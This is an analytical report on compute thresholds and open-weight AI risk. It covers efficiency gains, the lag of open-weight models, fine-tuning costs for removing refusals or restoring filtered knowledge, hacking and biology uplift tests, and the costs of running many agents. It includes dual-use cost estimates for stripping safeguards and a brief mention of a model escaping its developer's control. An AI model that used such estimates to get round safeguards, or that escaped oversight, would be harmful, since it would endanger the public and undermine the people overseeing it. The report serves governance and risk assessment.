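Here k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe, so that differences in ability should come from compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed level of ability, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

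exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At this rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Training it in a hundred days would require 29,000 H100s today, 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. After three years, training would take 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the Covenant-72B network has already used.

The estimate rests on a small base. The team had enough data to calculate k for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why. They give an overall range of 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues relies on an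 older figure of threefold. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference within three years:

| Yearly gain | Basis | 10^26 FLOP after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Figure cited in the treaty proposal | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
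| 20× | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Progress may also have sped up since the team collected its data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found OpenAI's pre-training loss falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured progress in what the finished models can do has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

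A small developer is unlikely to get the full benefit of better methods, however. Ho and colleagues had to assume that these methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become valuable only in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If much recent progress works this way, the steepest falls in the table won't happen, because each fall moves the training run to a smaller scale, where the new methods work less well.

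Covenant-72B is a discouraging example for small developers because training it on scattered GPUs captured little of the compute saving that was theoretically available. It achieved a nearly twofold saving over Llama-2-70B after 32 months. Over that time, a sixfold yearly gain would have compounded to about 120-fold, and a threefold gain to about 19-fold. Training over the internet accounts for some of the shortfall, and the comparison rests on a single exam.

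### What leading models take now

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the best models used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training loss in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

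*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to McCandlish, many of them used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributes the growth in ability more to better algorithms than to extra compute, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run.

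According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pre-training. That makes it roughly comparable to California's threshold, which also includes later fine-tuning. Counted this way, most of the year's Claude models would not meet the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold that applies to large developers to be lowered to 10^25.

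"Most" allows for exceptions among the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then would cut the compute for a new model of the same ability to a third of that, about 10^26. If that is right, a repeat of Fable 5 would still need 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, and only a developer with Anthropic's current methods could do it. Nesov also points out that the same FLOP total can represent quite different amounts of hardware, because chips do more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, about twice as many on an H100.

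The disclosure also weakens the evidence for a link between compute and ability among frontier models. 机器之心 gives scores from Anthropic's internal capabilities index, on which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gets 137 and its reasoning model o3 gets 149. Yet GPT-4.5 had the lower pre-training loss and, unlike o3, was one of only three models that the CSIS count placed above 10^26 FLOP. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pre-training loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Much of the improvement in such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that is easiest to spread over slow connections.

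A fixed threshold catches more developers over time, as Ball argued. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many will be far from the frontier by then.

### The work behind the final run

Even if the final training run takes less than 10^26 FLOP, a newcomer cannot match Anthropic by renting enough GPUs for one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, producing artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million at small-lot rental prices, or 2% of that,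 though part of the remainder pays for answering customers' requests rather than research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the inputs to research combine:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. A team with the same labour as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed (0.01^0.45 ≈ 0.13). With a hundredth of both, it would progress at a hundredth of the speed. The exponents are rough assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is sound, since researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

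AI can make up for some of the missing labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much it does so at Anthropic, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Tadepalli, METR attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute. Under the formula, a small team whose AI tools quadruple its labour makes only about 2.1 times as much progress if its compute stays the same.

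For a holder of small clusters, the main difficulty at this stage is the size of each experiment rather than slow connections, since most experiments are separate jobs. Someone with 2,000 H100s in clusters of sixteen can run 125 experiments at once, and each can use about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. That is less than a two-thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the team may discard methods that would help only at full size, or adopt some that stop working there. A leading company can test its ideas on much larger runs.

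A small holder could assemble the compute for a final run of 10^25 FLOP more easily than the methods, scored tasks and experience that would make the run worth its cost. Text for pre-training is fairly easy to collect, but reinforcement learning also needs tasks with reliable scoring, called environments, and Anthropic has thousands of them, according to 机器之心. The people who know how to keep a large run stable mostly work for companies that already have clusters.

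Thresholds on training compute do not reveal any of this research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. These figures would help governments understand large companies, but would not help them find a small team that copies methods others have already tested.

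### Downloading instead of training

Most people who want a capable model have no reason to train one themselves, because somebody else will publish one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's capability index. The typical gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other tests suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what an open-weight model can do on an unfamiliar problem. The lag has also been longer in the past. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry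 research firm, estimates that open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

These delays are short compared with the time it takes for the compute needed for training to fall substantially. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.8 in four months. A model that took 10^26 FLOP would still take 5.5 × 10^25, or about 16,000 H100s for a hundred days. After ten months it would take 2.2 × 10^25, or about 6,500 H100s for the same period. By then a model of similar ability would probably be available to download, and its user would need only enough GPUs to run it. Reductions in training compute therefore matter most for abilities that no developer is willing to publish.

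Distillation helps developers with less compute to keep up. In its simplest form, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The weaker model learns from solutions that it might otherwise have reached only after many failed attempts. This training can take little compute. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of answers takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 17 hours on one server with eight H100s. The answers also cost money, and a billion tokens won't transfer all of the stronger model's capabilities.

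Distillation makes training compute a poorer guide to ability, because the student model's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because this extra compute could distort the relationship they were measuring. Their sixfold rate therefore omits one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up. Outsiders can't easily tell how much open-weight developers depend on distillation, since a finished model doesn't come with a full record of its training data.

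A developer who relies on distillation also depends on access to a better model. Copying that model's answers narrows the gap but is a poor way to overtake it, and the company that owns it can cut off customers it catches distilling or keep its best model private. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. People distilling from Anthropic's public models were therefore copying a weaker model than the company's own researchers had. If leading companies withhold more models, the lag behind their internal systems could grow even while published comparisons show no change.

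### Whether defenders stay ahead

A lagging model might be harmless if better models protected everyone it could threaten. Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers normally discover a dangerous ability first and can use their lead to prepare, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also argue that large developers have more GPUs, so they can run more copies of a defensive model even after it has stopped improving.

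Software is the most favourable case for the argument. Once a defender finds a flaw and users install the repair, an attacker with a weaker model can no longer use it. But a better model only helps the defender find the flaw faster, and users still have to install the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The lagging model was dangerous even though defenders had already written the repairs, because it worked faster than the update process.

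Using a stronger model to find more flaws could even help attackers if each repair becomes public before users have it. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing the repair and the update together, but they can do little for machines whose owners never install updates.

Fraud and disinformation are mixed cases. A company that carries millions of messages has the computing power to screen them with a better model than the sender used. But a cloned voice on a private telephone call may never be screened. The defender's advantage depends on being in a position to use the better model, and many victims are not customers of any company in that position.

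The argument that more capable models can protect against weaker ones is weakest for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. A treatment also has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and better predictions shorten only part of that process. The attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that can give an attacker the necessary help therefore remains dangerous, however much more capable the best models become.

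The argument also does not apply if the strongest available model escapes its developer's control. Defenders would then have to rely on weaker systems, or on other copies of a model they no longer trust.

Where the argument holds, its strength depends on how long the lead is and whether defenders use it. Mythos dates from April 2026. Based on Epoch AI's average lag, an open-weight model with the same general ability would have been due around August; based on the private benchmarks, it would be due between December and February. Four months is enough to repair a browser, but probably not to replace a power grid's control systems or stockpile a new vaccine. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to look early for abilities that favour attackers and be ready to restrict their spread, which for open-weight models means acting before publication.

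## Adapting open-weight models on a few GPUs

People who download an open-weight model can change it without repeating its pre-training. A few hours on rented hardware can be enough to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. Giving it a dangerous ability it lacks is harder, and may take hundreds of GPUs for months.

### Memory runs out before arithmetic does

In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. Training adjusts them much as it did in pre-training, so the 6ND rule still gives the amount of arithmetic. Take Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its technical report, *Kimi K2*, gives it a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, takes

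6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Adapting the model would take one H100 about 133 hours at 40% utilisation and cost around $370 at the mid-2026 price of $2.75 an hour. Moonshot pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 15,500 times as much computation, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and two million H100-hours.

Fitting the model into memory is harder than getting enough compute to train it. The GPUs have to hold all one trillion parameters, even though each token uses only 32 billion. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 16 terabytes, which fills the memory of 200 H100s. Those 200 GPUs could train on the billion tokens in 40 minutes.

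Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on:

W_new = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's tables of numbers, B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. The product BA has the same shape as W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Only the numbers in B and A need the bulky training records. The fixed parameters take 2 bytes each at 16-bit precision, or half a byte if the user rounds them to 4 bits.

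LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic, because every token still has to pass through the whole model in both directions. The saving in memory is much larger. This table shows the smallest number of H100s that can hold models of various sizes, before allowing for the add-on itself and the text in progress:

| Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit model | LoRA, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
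| 6.9 billion | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 billion | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 billion | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 200 | 25 | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 560 | 70 | 18 |

The last row is for the model Moonshot released in July 2026. Its size comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at 4 bits, the model doesn't quite fit in the memory of the sixteen H100s that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. But the treaty's threshold is based on computing power rather than memory, so an owner could choose chips with more memory relative to their speed.

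A LoRA add-on can hold less new knowledge than the full model, so LoRA is better suited to changing a model's behaviour than to teaching it a new subject. One person can train the add-on and post the small file online, and everyone else then needs only enough hardware to run the adapted model.

### Removing refusals

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them usually stays in its parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo the safeguards. Each step in the paper's own experiments covered about 33,000 tokens. With steps of that size, fine-tuning a model like Kimi K2 for 300 steps would take a little over one H100-hour of arithmetic, which would cost about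 $4, though the user would still have to rent enough chips to hold the model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. A further round of reinforcement learning brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, while it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

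Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 had few effective safeguards to remove. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past these refusals without fine-tuning.

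The danger from a model that refuses nothing is limited by its abilities. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

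The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt in ten and reached step 17 on average. The two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven attempts in ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 considerably more reliable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models.

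All these tests used the models as their developers had trained them. AISI says it probably underestimated what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Fine-tuning a model for hacking might improve its results.

### Adding ability

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how much more dangerous further training could make an open-weight model. They assumed an attacker who had good engineers and a seven-figure budget for GPU time but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

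At $2.75 an hour, a fine-tuning budget of a million dollars pays for 364,000 H100-hours, or about 150 H100s for a hundred days. That is about 2,700 times as much as in the billion-token example. At 40% utilisation, it provides about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than all of Covenant-72B's training.

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it collections of expert questions, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

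The team compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The model's hacking ability improved much less. The team trained it on 264 practice challenges, but the gain on harder professional ones was within the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. The model's most common failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The developers had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so training it narrowly on hacking added little. The team estimated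 that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each, so repeated attempts would help only an attacker who could tolerate frequent failure.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" capability level in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but the study acknowledges that a stronger attempt might have produced a worse result. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training.

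The finding is also dated. It suggests that a well-funded attacker could not make an open-weight model from 2025 much more capable than its developer had, but it doesn't set a lasting limit, because attackers can start from a better model every few months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's hacking tests as closed models from November 2025 to February 2026.

Moonshot's next model is better evidence of how much ability later training can add. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. According to Maier, the two models share a base, and the newer one differs mainly in having had substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

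The score nearly tripled without a new pre-training run. The result probably differs from OpenAI's because Moonshot's training was broader. Wallace and colleagues added a few hundred hacking puzzles to a model that had already finished its general training, while Moonshot greatly extended the general training itself. An outsider could in principle extend a published model's general training in the same way, but would need far more than a rented server and a collection of puzzles.

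### Leaving dangerous material out

If a developer can't stop people from removing a model's refusals, it can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

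The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly broke the safeguards added to the others.

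But 10,000 steps cost very little. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single run costs about $50. They interpret the experiment as showing that up to 305 million tokens restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how long the models resisted fine-tuning. The attack used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

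Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79.

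Stronger methods for removing dangerous knowledge multiply the work an attacker must do to restore it, but that work is very small to begin with. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, its models needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to regain the medical knowledge as models treated with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge after training.

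*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by training against medical knowledge throughout pre-training, with one such step for every 50 ordinary ones. For a model with a billion parameters, this raised the amount of text needed to recover that knowledge from 0.1 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million. By the 6ND rule, one H100 could still train on that much text in about half a minute.

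Nobody has published a comparable test on a model close to the size of Kimi K2, so we can only extrapolate the cost of recovery for it. If recovery took the same 0.06% of pre-training as in *Deep Ignorance*, it would need around 9 billion tokens and 1,150 H100-hours, or about $3,200. The protein models needed a larger share, up to 0.4%, which would cost roughly $24,000 for Kimi K2. It is also unclear how the share changes with model size. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pre-training compute in the token-filtering study but a larger one in the protein study, though every model in the protein study had trained on the same amount of data.

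At these prices, the right text is probably harder to find than GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, and note that the collection and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make. Those documents were fairly harmless, and collecting real weapons knowledge would take rarer expertise. Training material is much easier to get when it is public, as protein sequences and many reports of software flaws are.

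Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge with the question. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when given a passage containing the answer, and none of the study's defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. *Deep Ignorance* notes that a person who already has the passage may not need the model. But an agent that can search and combine many sources is more useful than any single source.

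The evidence for filtering is also weaker than it first looked. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) finds that filtering's apparent advantage in one short comparison can disappear or reverse after a change that takes little compute and doesn't alter the models' answers. The result applies to the *Deep Ignorance* models and a small amount of fine-tuning. It suggests that slow relearning does not always mean the knowledge is missing.

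Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent attempt to use this defence on a leading model. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The released model scored 81%, while the 90.5% score came from a version trained with that material. The removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that the published DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scores 85.7%, so an attacker who wants a higher-scoring model could download that one instead.

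A larger effect would have been surprising. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, and hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Since K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, the cut probably did little to whatever the base had learned about hacking during pre-training. Whether cheap fine-tuning would recover the missing 9.5 points is unknown. Practice material is fairly easy to find, but OpenAI's 264 challenges barely improved gpt-oss, so a small set of challenges might not be enough.

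### Whether the weights matter more than the GPUs

One objection to worrying about small clusters is that the decisive event is the release of the weights. Removing a model's refusals takes so little hardware that a government would have to monitor individual servers to prevent it, and it could not miss any, because the owner of a single unmonitored server could share the modified model with everyone. AISI describes the risk from releasing highly capable hacking models as persistent and irreversible, because the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

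The objection is right about refusals, and largely right about filtered knowledge as long as the attacker can get the text. In both cases, rules on small numbers of GPUs would add almost no protection, and a government that wants to prevent the harm has to influence what developers publish.

Some developers already treat publication as a separate decision. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to learn roughly what a model can do, but leaves little time to prepare for it. Fine-tuning a model for harm before release, as OpenAI has done with its own, gives a better idea of the danger than testing only the version the public will download.

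The objection also strengthens the case for watching large clusters. Companies generally train the strongest open-weight models on their own large clusters, so a government with authority over such a company knows whom to approach before the weights are public. Other governments have much less influence. The US and UK governments could test Kimi K3 in July, but Moonshot made the decision to publish it.

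GPUs still matter for adding abilities to a model. A published model makes serious reinforcement learning possible, but the training still takes far more computation than removing refusals. Even Prime Intellect chose a central cluster for INTELLECT-3. The technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), describes what such a run needs besides GPUs, including a library of training tasks and a system of isolated machines where the model can safely run the code it writes.

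The run's software still lets machines generate attempts with a slightly outdated model, as in INTELLECT-2, so the run doesn't show that a central cluster is necessary. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3's success to lead to larger decentralised runs.

LoRA would make it even easier to scatter the work across sites, because the sites generating attempts would keep the original model and replace only a small add-on. At 16 bits per parameter, sending a complete new version of Kimi K3 over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than 12 hours. Sending an add-on a hundredth of that size takes seven and a half minutes.

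Each of those sites would still need enough GPU memory to hold the model. At 4 bits, a copy of Kimi K3 takes up most of the GPU memory in three servers with eight H100s each, and the chips sharing it need fast links. A small cloud with 500 linked H100s could run about 20 copies, but someone with a single gaming card could not take part. For a model of this size, small professional clusters are therefore the fragmented capacity that matters.

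Such a cluster could do a good deal without attracting attention. A million dollars would rent 150 H100s for a hundred days. One small cloud could easily supply them, and splitting the job between two or three would reduce efficiency only slightly. However, a training run of this size is not always exempt from the law. Under Europe's rule, a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties after using a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold seems high for a model that took 10^25 FLOP, but Kimi K2 took only about 3 × 10^24. At 40% utilisation, somebody fine-tuning it would reach the threshold after spending about $1.9 million, though the regulator would still depend on that person to report it.

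## Running many copies of a model on scattered GPUs

Slow connections between owners hardly matter for running many copies of an open-weight model, adapted or not, because only the GPUs that share a copy need fast links. A thousand servers with a thousand owners can run a thousand copies if each server has enough memory to hold the model.

### What one server can run

Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, just fits on an ordinary AI server. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it takes up

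10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. If the weights of a model with Kimi K2's design take about 500 GB and the software needs 40 GB, about 100 GB is left to hold a processed form of the text the model is working on. Each token of that text takes about 70 kilobytes, so the server has room for about 1.4 million tokens.

One copy of the model can serve many agents at once, where an agent is one continuous session in which the model reads, plans and uses tools. With 50 agents on the server, each can hold about 28,000 tokens, or roughly 21,000 words, in its context.

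Their speed depends mainly on how fast the GPUs can read their own memory. To write one more token for every agent, the GPUs read at most all the parameters and all the stored text, or 600 GB. Eight H100s can together read about 27 terabytes a second, so each round takes at least 22 milliseconds. If they manage half that speed in practice, the server produces

50 agents × 22 tokens per second = 1,100 tokens per second

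Each agent then writes about 16 words a second. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, the server costs $22 an hour, or 44 cents per agent.

In early 2025, DeepSeek reported a much higher average of 14,800 tokens a second for each server generating text. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's shorter conversations, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. At that length, the lone server above could handle 280 conversations at once and write around 6,200 tokens a second. DeepSeek also spread each copy of the model over 18 servers with fast links between them, so each GPU stored fewer parameters and had room for more conversations. If that accounts for the rest, fragmentation makes inference a little more than twice as expensive but doesn't prevent anyone from running the model.

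### A thousand servers

On the more cautious estimate, a thousand such servers, with 8,000 H100s in total, could run 50,000 agents and would rent for about $16 million a month. These servers would be easier to find than 8,000 H100s for a training run, because they don't have to be free at the same time or use the same type of chip, and if an owner takes one back, only the agents on that server stop.

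OpenAI, by comparison, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, over 200 times as many. By the same arithmetic, that hardware could run more than 10 million agents, although OpenAI needs much of it for research and training. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer systems are apparently improving faster at running agents than at raw arithmetic, so the owners of older H100s may be falling behind faster than chip counts suggest.

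But an attacker doesn't need to match OpenAI's output. Fifty thousand agents would give a criminal group a workforce the size of a large company's, and even a single server would give it the equivalent of 50 more workers.

### What longer and repeated attempts add

The owner of a server can also run fewer agents and let each one reason for longer or retry after a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that a smaller model can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems if it uses its inference compute well. The gain depends on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

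McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such gains at AISI. They raised the number of tokens a model could use on each task, had it summarise its earlier work when it ran short of room, and let it submit new answers repeatedly. On five tests outside hacking, going beyond the longest attempts that evaluators usually allow had these average effects:

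| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

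The two software tests show little gain partly because evaluators already allow long attempts, so the researchers raised the limit on attempt length less than twofold. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Hacking ability kept improving for longer. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI also used for Kimi K3, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

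Sonnet's result suggests that extra inference can't replace a skill the model lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher than older ones when given large amounts of inference, mostly because they can solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. Someone who downloads a lagging open-weight model therefore probably gets less out of long attempts than a customer of the best closed model.

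Long attempts are affordable when the target is valuable. In its five tests outside hacking, AISI let models keep up to about 130,000 tokens in context. At that length, the server running Kimi K2 can hold only about ten agents. Suppose an attempt uses 50 million tokens, of which the model writes a tenth and reads the rest. At 22 tokens a second, probably an underestimate for a server with so few agents, the attempt would take 2.6 days and cost about $145. Attempts on 10,000 targets would cost $1.45 million.

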